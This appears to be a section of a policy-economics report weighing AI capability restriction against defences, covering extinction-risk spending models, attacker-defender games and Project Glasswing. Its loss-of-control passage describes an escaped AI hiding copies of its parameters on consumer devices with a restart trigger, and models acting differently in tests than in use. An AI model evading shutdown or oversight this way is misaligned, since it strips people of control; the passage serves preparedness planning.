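Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious value of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Under the baseline assumptions, the full model gives spending of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When Jones draws the uncertain figures at random from wide ranges, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%, average spending is above 8%.

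The best amount to spend is zero in some of his scenarios, mainly those in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If we keep his other baseline figures, his formula gives zero once the risk is below about 0.24%, so somebody who thinks the risk is a quarter of his estimate can accept the whole model and spend almost nothing. He assumes his figure for effectiveness rather than measuring it, and he tries values from 0% to 99%. The money can go on anything that makes extinction less likely, not only restriction, and this includes the isolated refuges that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class as resilience.

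Risk aversion has a much larger effect on whether to build the technology. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for the growth. With somewhat greater risk aversion, they would accept 2% or less, because they already live well and would rather live longer than consume more. But if AI also halved death rates from disease, even the more risk-averse people would accept about 25%. Restricting such a system would mean more deaths from disease as well as lower incomes, and any assessment of the restriction should count both.

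Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a greater threat of extinction can weaken the incentive to reduce it. In their model, the risk recurs every year, so people who acknowledge it become less willing to make sacrifices for a future they may not reach. At a yearly risk of 10%, humanity can expect to survive ten years. Permanently cutting that risk to 9% adds about one year, while cutting it from 2% to 1% adds fifty. Jones's result avoids this problem because the risk in his model occurs only once.

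A recurring risk can even turn safety measures into complements, because each one lengthens the future that the other protects. Suppose prevention and response would each halve a yearly extinction risk of 4%. Either alone adds 25 years of expected survival, and both together add 75. They become substitutes again if people discount the future for other reasons at more than about 2% a year, half the extinction risk. For a yearly risk of 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 0.05%, so I doubt the effect matters outside extreme scenarios.

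### More than one catastrophe

Governments also have to think about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that governments cannot decide what to spend on each threat by valuing it separately from the others.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up a fixed share of consumption both now and at that date. With moderate risk aversion, it would give up to 40% to prevent one but only 60% to prevent both, because further sacrifice is more painful for people who have already given up 40%. If each catastrophe costs 35% to prevent, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society does best to prevent only one, because once it has paid for the first, it would give up at most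 33% of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than the cost.

A government can choose the wrong catastrophes to prevent if it starts with the worst and works down the list. In Martin and Pindyck's example with three catastrophes, preventing the first offers by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. Society should choose that one if it can prevent only one, but its best plan is to prevent the other two and leave the first alone. Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven actual threats, including viruses, climate change and bioterrorism, but not AI. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates how the best set to prevent varies in a complicated way with risk aversion and patience.

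The ordinary test still works for small projects, so a country can decide on backups for its hospitals without considering what it should spend on preventing asteroid impacts. But 15.8% of GDP is large enough that whether to spend it on AI risk depends on what else the same people are paying to prevent. The same difficulty arises with a restriction that gives up a large part of future growth.

Other dangers can also make preventing a given catastrophe more valuable. In the two-catastrophe example, society would give up 40% to prevent one catastrophe when the other is also coming, but 33% if there were no other. The second catastrophe would leave people poorer, so the first would hurt them more. This holds for catastrophes that destroy wealth, provided risk aversion is high enough. Growiec and Prettner's extinction risk has the opposite effect because it shortens the future instead of making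 it poorer.

### Responding to loss of control

Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has two worst cases in mind. Somebody could use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or a superhuman AI could itself wipe people out. Vaccines and refuges offer some defence against the virus. One argument for relying entirely on restriction in the second case is that no later measure will help once an AI system has escaped human control.

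That is probably too strong. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on the difference between these two cases. An AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, and to operate worldwide it would also need factories and robots. Responders can first contain the system by cutting off some of these, then remove it before restoring them. For accidents, such as interactions between AI agents that get out of control, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. For a system that actively resists, he proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, and people would have to authorise each one.

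A severe step such as switching off power and production on a large scale would disrupt medical care, food and water, and Gruetzemacher expects this could affect billions of people. Removing the AI system might also fail, because it could hide copies of its parameters on consumer devices, along with a program that restarts it when news reports suggest the emergency is over.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find that governments are not ready for even the early stages of such an incident. There is no agreed threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Detection relies heavily on tests that developers run before release, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Containment may not work if the system has gained control of significant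 resources before anyone notices.

Response planning could reduce some of the harm downstream, but nobody has shown that it would work against a capable system. In the split model, it moves some of the harm from the part that defence cannot reduce to the part that it can, but the damage from the shutdown itself remains. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and backup power to carry people through a shutdown. He argues that officials would then be more willing to order one. If he is right, these investments and the shutdown plans are complements, since each is more valuable when the other exists.

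Restriction can make containment more valuable too. If a developer keeps a model's parameters in one data centre, responders may need to disconnect only that building, but the same shutdown plan achieves much less once thousands of people have downloaded the parameters.

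## Attackers who respond to defence

In the basic model, the probability of an attack depends only on restriction. Real attackers also consider how well a target defends itself, and some give up or go elsewhere. If good defence alone makes an attacker give up, restriction has nothing left to prevent. But sometimes an attacker gives up only when faced with both measures, and then each makes the other more valuable.

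### The attacker's calculation

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's theory of crime. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as choices that society makes and pays for, knowing that offenders will respond. Because preventing crime also costs money, society's total loss is lowest when it tolerates some crime, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

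Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, writes out the offender's side for a car thief, who steals a car if

payment × chance of success − cost of prison × chance of failure ≥ cost of the attempt

Deterrence means making a harmful act not worth attempting. Defenders can do this by changing the attacker's chance of success, gain from success, or cost of trying. Against a criminal who locks up a company's files and demands a ransom, staff training lowers the chance of success, backups lower the ransom the company will pay, and limits on access to AI models raise the cost of the attempt.

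Suppose a phishing campaign costs $3,000 to run and has a 20% chance of success. Success earns the criminal $50,000 and costs the victim $1 million. These figures are invented, and the example ignores the risk of prison. The criminal expects to earn $10,000, so he attacks. Training that halves the chance of success reduces his expected earnings to $5,000. He still attacks, but the victim's expected loss falls from $200,000 to $100,000. Access limits that double the criminal's costs to $6,000 achieve nothing alone, because he still expects to earn $10,000. With both measures, he would spend $6,000 to earn an expected $5,000, so he doesn't attack. Adding the limits to the training therefore saves the victim an expected $100,000, which makes the two measures complements. If the training had instead cut the chance of success to 5%, it would have deterred the criminal without any limits.

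### A race to find the flaw

Preventing a break-in and ending one quickly both discourage attackers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, by Subhabrata Majumdar and Rajlakshmi Chavan, includes both in one model. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender of an AI system commits first, choosing two rates. The discovery rate, m, is how fast the defender finds and closes flaws before an attacker uses them. The repair rate, u, is how fast the defender ends a break-in that has already happened. If u is 2 a month, a break-in lasts half a month on average.

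The attacker then pays for a search effort that finds flaws at rate x, and finds the flaw first with probability x/(x+m). Access is worth v a month to the attacker and lasts 1/u months on average. If k is the cost of raising x by one unit, the attacker's expected profit is

(v/u)·x/(x+m) − k·x

Let t be v/k, which equals the value of access multiplied by the attacker's search productivity and divided by the cost of effort. It measures the incentive to attack. Profit is highest where (x+m)² = tm/u, and at that point the defender wins the race with probability √(mu/t). Once m times u reaches t, the attacker's best effort is zero. Below that point,

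expected loss = (L/u)·(1 − √(mu/t))

where L is the defender's loss for each month of a break-in.

Suppose L is $40 million, m and u are both 1, and t is 4. The defender wins the race half the time, and the expected loss is $20 million. Doubling the repair rate cuts the loss to $5.9 million, partly because a shorter break-in is worth less to the attacker, who therefore searches less. If the attacker searched as hard as before, the loss would fall only to $10 million.

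Better discovery, by contrast, can make the attacker search harder. If m rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker's search rate rises from 0.75 to 1, because the defender's search would now usually finish before a slower one. The chance of a break-in still falls, from 75% to 50%. A company that judges its defences by the number of attempted attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that they were failing.

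Discovery and repair are substitutes in this model. Raising the discovery rate m from 1 to 2 saves $8.3 million when the repair rate u is 1, but only $5.9 million when u is 2, because each break-in it prevents would have ended sooner. When repair gets cheaper, the best plan therefore uses more repair and less discovery. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a unit of discovery costs 1.5 and a unit of repair costs 2, and the best rates are 1.09 for discovery and 1.63 for repair. If the price of repair falls to 1.7, their formulas give 1.00 and 1.77. The chance of a break-in stays at one in three, but break-ins end sooner.

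"Complementarity" in their proofs refers to complementary slackness, a rule of optimisation, and not to economic complements. Under this rule, a defender following the best plan either spends nothing extra on a measure or buys it until its marginal benefit equals its price. The rule holds whether the measures are substitutes or complements.

### Restriction as a weaker incentive to attack

Majumdar and Chavan do not model restriction of AI capability, so the following calculation uses their published formula but is not one of their results. Restriction can reduce t because a less capable model makes the attacker's search less productive and checks on customers make it more expensive. Suppose restriction halves t from 4 to 2 and leaves the defender's rates unchanged.

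| Defence | Expected loss, t = 4 | Expected loss, t = 2 | Saving from restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, u = 1 | $20.0m | $11.7m | $8.3m |
| Faster discovery: m = 2, u = 1 | $11.7m | $0 | $11.7m |
| Faster repair: m = 1, u = 2 | $5.9m | $0 | $5.9m |
| Much faster discovery: m = 4, u = 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Halving t multiplies the defender's chance of winning the race by 1.41, up to a maximum of 100%. Restriction therefore raises a 50% chance to 71%, a gain of 21 percentage points. With faster discovery, restriction raises the chance from 71% to 100%, a gain of 29 points, so the two are complements. Restriction also gains 29 points with faster repair, but faster repair halves the damage from each break-in. Preventing a break-in is then worth less, so restriction and repair are substitutes. With much faster discovery, the attacker gives up even without restriction.

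As discovery gets cheaper, the best level of restriction can therefore rise and then fall. Suppose the restriction costs $10 million, repair stays at 1, and the defender can buy any amount of extra discovery.

| Price of a unit of discovery | Best plan | Total cost, including expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $12m | No restriction, m = 1 | $20m |
| $8m | Restriction, m = 2 | $18m |
| $4m | No restriction, m = 4 | $12m |

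When discovery costs $12 million, neither discovery nor the restriction is worth its cost. At $8 million, it is worth using both together to stop the attacks, but stopping them with discovery alone is still too expensive. At $4 million, discovery alone is enough to stop them. The basic model, in which cheaper defence always lowers restriction, describes only the second price cut, because the first one raises restriction.

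One of Majumdar and Chavan's own experiments has a similar pattern. They raise the attacker's cost of effort, which reduces t, and work out the defender's best response. When that cost is very low, the defender spends all the additional money on repair. As it rises, the best discovery rate increases from 1 to about 3.7, then returns to 1 once the existing defences are enough to deter attackers. The best repair rate falls from 2.4 to 1 over the same range.

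The model also differs from the basic one, in which each extra unit of restriction achieved less than the one before. With m and u at 1, halving t from 16 to 8 saves $4.1 million, and the next three halvings save $5.9 million, $8.3 million and $11.7 million. After that the attacker gives up. A weak restriction may therefore be poor value even where a stronger one is worth its cost, though the cost of successive halvings could also rise.

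All of this assumes that restriction slows only the attacker. If it also halved the defender's discovery rate, from 2 to 1, the expected loss would stay at $11.7 million (see "When defenders need the restricted capability").

### Moving to other targets

An attacker who gives up on one target may choose another. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can cancel much of the benefit of defence.

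*Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) models a group that divides its resources between violence and other activities, such as propaganda, and divides the violence among several targets. When one target protects itself, the group gains less from violence overall, so it does less of it. But the other targets become relatively more attractive, and if the group can see who has protection, it attacks the others more. If there are ten identical targets and the total amount of violence is fixed, driving nine units of effort away from one target adds one unit against each of the others.

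A private owner ignores this harm to the neighbours and so may buy more protection than is good for society. Lakdawalla and Zanjani use this argument to explain why governments supported terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks. They suggest that subsidised insurance discourages owners from protecting themselves at one another's expense.

The problem is worse when the group attacks only the weakest target. If all targets are equally protected, any one of them can avoid attack by spending slightly more than the rest. The others then have to respond, so no level of spending is stable. Lakdawalla and Zanjani call this an arms race among targets.

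Attackers can't avoid protected targets if they can't tell which ones are protected. The best evidence comes from Lojack, a small radio tracker that owners hide in their cars and police switch on after a theft. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that the introduction of Lojack was associated with a sharp fall in car theft, while other crime rates hardly changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of their working paper, reports that theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after Lojack came on sale. Some of those falls may have had other causes. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers installed in central cities prevented one theft a year.

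The tracker is self-insurance for its owner. The police recover 95% of stolen cars that have one, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and the average loss is about $1,000 instead of $4,000. A thief can't see the tracker, so it doesn't make the car less likely to be stolen than the car beside it. But it makes stealing any car riskier, which makes it self-protection for the city. The owner and the owner's insurer receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimate that another tracker in a high-crime area benefits society by fifteen times its cost, so private owners buy far too few.

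In Mexico, Ford installed the same tracker in certain new models and advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts of those models fell by about 55% in the states with the service. However, thefts of cars without the tracker, especially cars of the same models, rose in neighbouring states and offset most of that reduction. He found no significant change in distant states.

Better defence of one target can make restriction more valuable if it displaces attackers to a target where they do more harm. Suppose a criminal would make the same profit from a successful attack on a bank or a hospital, and can attack only one of them. An attack on the bank has a 20% chance of success and would cost society $10 million if it succeeded. An attack on the hospital has a 15% chance and would cost $30 million. The criminal attacks the bank, and expected harm is $2 million. If the bank cuts the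 chance of a successful attack to 10%, the criminal switches to the hospital, and expected harm rises to $4.5 million. A restriction that halves the number of attacks is therefore worth $1 million before the bank improves its defences and $2.25 million afterwards.

That is a reason to prefer defences that cover every target at once, such as a repair to software that the bank and the hospital both use. It is a weaker reason to restrict access to AI models, because attackers can also switch between models. If one developer limits access while an open-weight model is almost as useful, the incentive to attack barely changes. In the race model, a restriction that reduces t only from 4 to 3.6 saves $1.1 million instead of $8.3 million.

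### Pushing attackers towards worse attacks

Attackers can also change their methods. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that spending on detecting attacks can increase the risk of a catastrophe. Their preliminary monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, considers firms that rely on AI agents, programs that take actions such as making payments. An attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that monitoring can detect and undetectable attacks that do irreversible damage. As monitoring improves, the attacker shifts effort to the undetectable attacks. In a numerical example, the share of effort going into these attacks rises from 14% with no monitoring to nearly 100%, and the harm they do more than doubles.

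Their theorem on budgets, numbered 5.28, works out what this implies for a defender with a fixed budget B. The defender spends D on detection and the rest on prevention. Prevention here means taking a dangerous power away from the agents a firm already uses, for instance through a hard limit on the payments they can make. It doesn't mean restricting which models exist. Total risk is

h·e^(−D) + λ·(1 + δD)·e^(−2(B−D))

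The first term is ordinary, reversible harm, which starts at h and falls as detection increases. The second is catastrophic harm, where λ is the attacker's capability and δ measures how strongly detection diverts attackers towards catastrophe. The exponent has a 2 because prevention both removes some opportunities for catastrophe and makes the remaining ones less worth pursuing.

The first dollar moved from prevention to detection reduces ordinary harm at the rate h. It raises catastrophic harm at the rate λ(2+δ)e^(−2B), where the 2 comes from the prevention given up and the δ from the diversion. The best detection budget is therefore zero whenever

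λ ≥ h·e^(2B)/(2+δ)

When B, h and δ all equal 1, the threshold is 2.46. If the attacker's capability is 50% above the threshold, spending the whole budget on prevention leaves a risk of 1.50, while splitting it equally leaves 2.65. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a defender facing a sufficiently capable attacker should spend nothing on detection.

That advice depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Most of the result comes from assuming that detection can do nothing about catastrophic attacks and competes with prevention for a fixed budget. Diversion accounts for only part of it, since the threshold would still exist, at 3.69, without any diversion (δ = 0). The size of the budget matters even more. Doubling B raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2, because a richer defender can buy plenty of prevention and still have money for monitoring. The model also assumes that the attacker never gives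 up, whereas in Majumdar and Chavan's model an attacker who faces better discovery and faster repair can stop searching.

The theorem compares two kinds of downstream defence, but a cut in λ can represent upstream restriction. The figures here are again calculated from the published formula. With one unit of prevention and no detection, reducing λ by 1 lowers risk by 0.14. If a unit of detection is added, the same cut lowers risk by 0.27, because more of the attacks are then catastrophic. If a unit of prevention is added instead, the cut lowers risk by only 0.02. Restriction therefore complements detection and substitutes for prevention.

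### Where the models fail

Some attackers do not weigh costs and benefits the way these models require. Lakdawalla and Zanjani call a group "radical" if it would put everything into violence even after its targets improved their protection. If such a group can't see who has protection, more protection doesn't change how much it attacks or whom it targets. Careless developers, who intend no harm, respond to different incentives (see "Liability after harm and safety rules before it").

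The results for restriction can reverse if attackers ignore defence. Suppose the attacker in the race model always makes the same effort, which gives a search rate of 1, and restriction halves that rate by making the search less productive. Restriction then saves $6.7 million when m is 1, $5.3 million when m is 2 and $3.6 million when m is 4. Restriction and discovery are substitutes over this range, as in the basic model, but restriction is still useful when defence is strong because the attacker never gives up. If restriction only made the search more expensive, this attacker would pay more and make the same effort, so restriction would save nothing.

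The race model also assumes that attackers know how good the defence is. An attacker can sometimes see guards and fences, but can rarely tell how quickly a company would notice an intruder. If the company doubles its repair rate in secret, its expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. If the attacker knew, it would fall to $5.9 million, so the company has a reason to publicise its defences. But it may be better for society if attackers know only the general standard, because an attacker who can't identify the weak targets has no reason to move towards them. The thieves in Boston, for example, apparently knew that some cars had trackers, but not which ones.

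Finally, nobody has measured the parameters. Majumdar and Chavan describe theirs as "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data", and Nagaraj and Lee say much the same of their own. The sign of the interaction depends on these parameters. In the race model, when a restriction halves t, more discovery raises the restriction's value if the defender finds fewer than 71% of the flaws first, and lowers it if the defender finds more than that. That share is hard to estimate because attackers don't report the flaws they find.

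Past incidents may be a poor guide to the worst attacks. Nagaraj and Lee point out that most recorded attacks come from criminals who want money and avoid targets that would bring severe retaliation. In one of their examples, such a criminal attacks a shared AI model only if at least 36 firms depend on it, while an attacker who mainly wants to cause damage attacks once five do. Analysts can therefore learn little about the second kind of attacker from records of the first, and the second kind may leave no incidents to study before a catastrophic one.

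## Restriction that buys time for defence

The basic model treats restriction as permanent, but most limits on AI capabilities are temporary. Competitors catch up and costs fall until a capability that one company guarded is available on ordinary hardware. The value of a temporary limit depends on what defenders do while it lasts. Restriction and defence are complements if the harm comes from weaknesses that defenders can repair in that time, but they are usually substitutes if the harm arrives at a steady rate.

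### Why restriction usually delays access

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how AI capabilities spread through improvements in compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. When efficiency improves, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). In their illustration, the largest investor reaches a dangerous capability first. By the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it, the largest investor can build a much better model.

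Suppose a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train at first, and the cost halves every year. A developer with $125 million can afford it after three years. A restriction that doubles this developer's costs, perhaps by forcing it to buy chips through smugglers, adds one more year. In general, a restriction that multiplies costs by k buys

extra time = halving time × log₂(k)

If costs halve every six months instead, the same restriction delays access by only six months. To prevent access for good, a government would have to keep tightening the restriction as fast as costs fell.

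The hardware needed for a given level of performance can shrink quickly too. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. At that pace, a control that left an attacker with a tenth of the memory would delay them by roughly a year. The tests measure general ability, not skill in hacking or biology, and Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to score well on them. Puri also found that ordinary uses such as predicting protein structures took more computing than any of the simulated scams and disinformation campaigns. A limit tight enough to stop those campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate work.

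### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argues that society should use this period to build defences, because it can't indefinitely keep the capability from spreading.

Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two policy targets. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, and the other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid or make smallpox. Controls on chip exports can limit how many organisations build the enormous computing clusters that frontier models require, but they can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed capability, and Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster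 can often run on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

Toner still wants some restriction. She values the current practice of companies keeping their newest models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. She also wants better forecasts, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, because forecasts let defenders start sooner. Her suggestions for them include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

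Toner thinks defenders with the best model will beat attackers with an older one in some cases, but treats this as only one part of adaptation. A better model may find a flaw in a hospital's software and even write the patch, but somebody at the hospital still has to install it. This is a reason to doubt the objection that the frontier is the right target because defenders with the best model can always win.

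Toner concedes a more serious objection, that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking. Preparation may never be enough for some threats, and a government facing one of them has a stronger reason to keep restrictions in place for as long as it can. Toner also excludes the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

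She may disagree with supporters of nonproliferation less than it seems. She reports that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, which is close to her own position.

### When harm comes from a stock of flaws

As an invented example, suppose the world's software contains 10,000 serious flaws, each of which would cost society $1 million if attackers exploited it. Attackers can't find the flaws without a new AI model. On the day they get it, they exploit every flaw that remains.

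If defenders repair 1,000 flaws a month, each month of delay lets them remove 1,000 flaws before attackers can use them, which saves $1 billion. At 2,000 repairs a month, each month of delay saves $2 billion. Delay and repair are therefore complements. Three months of delay saves nothing if defenders make no repairs, and a repair programme saves nothing without delay, because attackers strike before it can start. Three months of delay with 1,000 repairs a month saves $3 billion.

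This stops once defenders have repaired everything. At 2,000 repairs a month they finish after five months, so a sixth month of delay saves nothing, whereas at 1,000 a month it still saves $1 billion. Faster repair therefore makes the first five months of delay more valuable and later months less valuable.

Suppose each month of delay costs $1.5 billion in forgone benefits (see "Estimating the marginal cost of restriction"), and ignore the cost of the repairs.

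| Repairs a month | Saving from each month of delay | Months until the stock runs out | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1bn | 10 | None |
| 2,000 | $2bn | 5 | 5 months |
| 4,000 | $4bn | 2.5 | 2.5 months |

As repair gets faster, the best level of restriction first rises and then falls, as it did in the race between attackers and defenders. A government that sees defence improving therefore also needs to know how much of the stock is left before it can tell whether to lengthen or shorten a delay.

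Forecasts have the same effect as delay in this model. If a good forecast lets defenders start a month earlier, they make another 1,000 or 2,000 repairs before release, and users don't wait any longer for the AI system.

In practice, attackers would need time to exploit the flaws, and defenders would keep repairing them after release. Suppose attackers can exploit 1,000 flaws a month after release. If defenders also repair 1,000 a month, attackers reach half of the remaining flaws first. A month's delay lets defenders repair 1,000 flaws before release, which prevents 500 attacks and saves $0.5 billion. If defenders repair 2,000 a month, attackers reach only a third of the remaining flaws first, and a month's delay saves $0.67 billion. Delay and repair are still complements, but doubling the repair rate now raises the value of delay by a third instead of doubling it.

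### When harm arrives at a steady rate

Other harms don't depend on a stock that defenders can use up before release. Suppose a model lets criminals run scams that cost the public $100 million a month for as long as they have it. Counting losses over the next two years, each month of delay saves $100 million.

Banks are building a system that will block the scams completely and be ready in six months, whether or not anyone delays the model. Each of the first six months of delay saves $100 million. A seventh month saves nothing, though it would save another $100 million without the system. A nine-month delay alone saves $0.9 billion, the system alone saves $1.8 billion, and the two together save $2.4 billion. The interaction is 2.4 − 0.9 − 1.8, or −$0.3 billion, so the delay and the system are substitutes. With a delay of six months or less, the interaction is zero.

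In the first model, a month of delay leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit on release day, whereas in the second it removes one month of scams and has no effect on the months after release. The delayed release and the hospitals' filter were complements because most of the harm in that example came soon after release.

The risk of a rare catastrophe can also be treated as a steady flow of expected harm. Suppose once an AI model is available, there is a 1% chance each month that somebody uses it to start a pandemic costing $100 billion. A month of delay is then worth $1 billion. If a stockpile of protective equipment would halve the loss, this falls to $0.5 billion once the stockpile is ready. Several of Toner's proposals for biosecurity seem to fit this flow model better than the stock model. Her advice to prepare during the buffer still holds, since each month without the AI model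 avoids a risk that preparation has not yet reduced. But better preparation would then be a reason to shorten the delay, whereas with software flaws it can be a reason to lengthen it.

### Overloaded defences and early warning

Restriction can also make defence more valuable by keeping the number of attacks within what defenders can handle. Suppose criminals launch 100 attacks a month, each costing $1 million, and a response team can handle 60. Restricting the AI model would prevent 40 of them.

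| What the team does | Saving from team alone | Saving from restriction alone | Saving from both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses if more than 60 attacks arrive | $0 | $40m | $100m | +$60m |
| Stops 60 and misses the rest | $60m | $40m | $100m | $0 |
| Has expanded and can stop all 100 | $100m | $40m | $100m | −$40m |

The measures are complements only if overload makes the team worse at handling attacks it could otherwise stop. An emergency room may behave like this when staff spend their time sorting patients instead of treating them. A spam filter probably doesn't, because it can process each message separately. If the team could collapse, a restriction that is slightly too weak loses most of its value. If it prevented only 30 attacks, 70 would still arrive, the team would still collapse, and the saving would be $30 million.

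A restriction can also give defenders warning. Suppose attackers will target either hospitals or banks, with equal probability, and cause $10 million of damage unless defenders have protected the right one. Defenders can protect only one. If they guess, their work saves an expected $5 million. If the developer first offers the model only through accounts it can monitor, it may see which targets customers are probing. Defenders who know the target can save the full $10 million. Monitoring saves nothing if nobody acts on it, so monitoring and defence are complements. Reports of early incidents can help in the same way if the developer or the victim passes them on.

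Monitoring can also drive away the people it is meant to watch. Puri notes that OpenAI closed several accounts that had used its models for cyberattacks, and argues that this makes small offline models more attractive to criminals. If criminals planning to attack hospitals switch to offline models and those planning to attack banks don't, warnings based on monitoring will lead defenders to protect banks instead of hospitals.

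### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic put something like Toner's proposal into practice. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it to the public. About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the result as "a window of time" in which defenders could repair flaws before malicious actors obtained similar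 models.

The partners quickly found far more flaws than anyone could repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, put their total at more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that software makers had released over 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 flaws. The data come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher.

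The open-source figures are easier to follow over time because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the early figures to a security mailing list under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
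| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate of repair, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years.

These maintainers, many of them volunteers, are also a real example of overload. Anthropic wrote in May that several were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports. The overload came from people trying to help, not from attackers. A general release of the model would have let many more people send in reports at once, so holding it back may have protected the maintainers' time as well as their software.

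Critics think the results are worse than Anthropic's figures suggest. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. That would put recent repairs at about eight a month. The ledger leaves out the partners' repairs to their own software, and the dashboard gives 629, though Poireault (2026) reported the 217 as the result of the whole project in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its numbers.

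Some of the reports don't need a patch. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six as low in severity and were still assessing the other nine. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but Anthropic sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without that review, which helps explain the gap. VulnCheck also counted more than 1,600 duplicates. The true backlog is therefore smaller than 4,458, though nobody outside the project can say by how much.

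A patch also doesn't protect anyone until users install it. The usual convention is to keep the details of a flaw secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch is available, so users can update first. This is a small adaptation buffer that the software industry has used for years.

### Was the buffer long enough?

In June 2026 Anthropic expected that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If so, defenders would have 8 to 14 months from the April launch. The 9,300 patches took about six months, or roughly 1,550 a month. At that rate, defenders would have made between 12,400 and 21,700 repairs by the end of the buffer, or 9% to 16% of the flaws counted by October. Even if every patch went to a flaw of high or critical severity, at least a third of the flaws that severe would remain. Delay and repair are complements in this range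 of the stock model. Defenders wouldn't run out of flaws to fix, so each extra month of delay allows another month of repairs, and doubling the repair rate would double the benefit of that month.

The forecast comes from Anthropic, which imposed the restriction, and the buffer may have been shorter than forecast. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with public models, and restricting Mythos gave defenders little extra time. Anthropic agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

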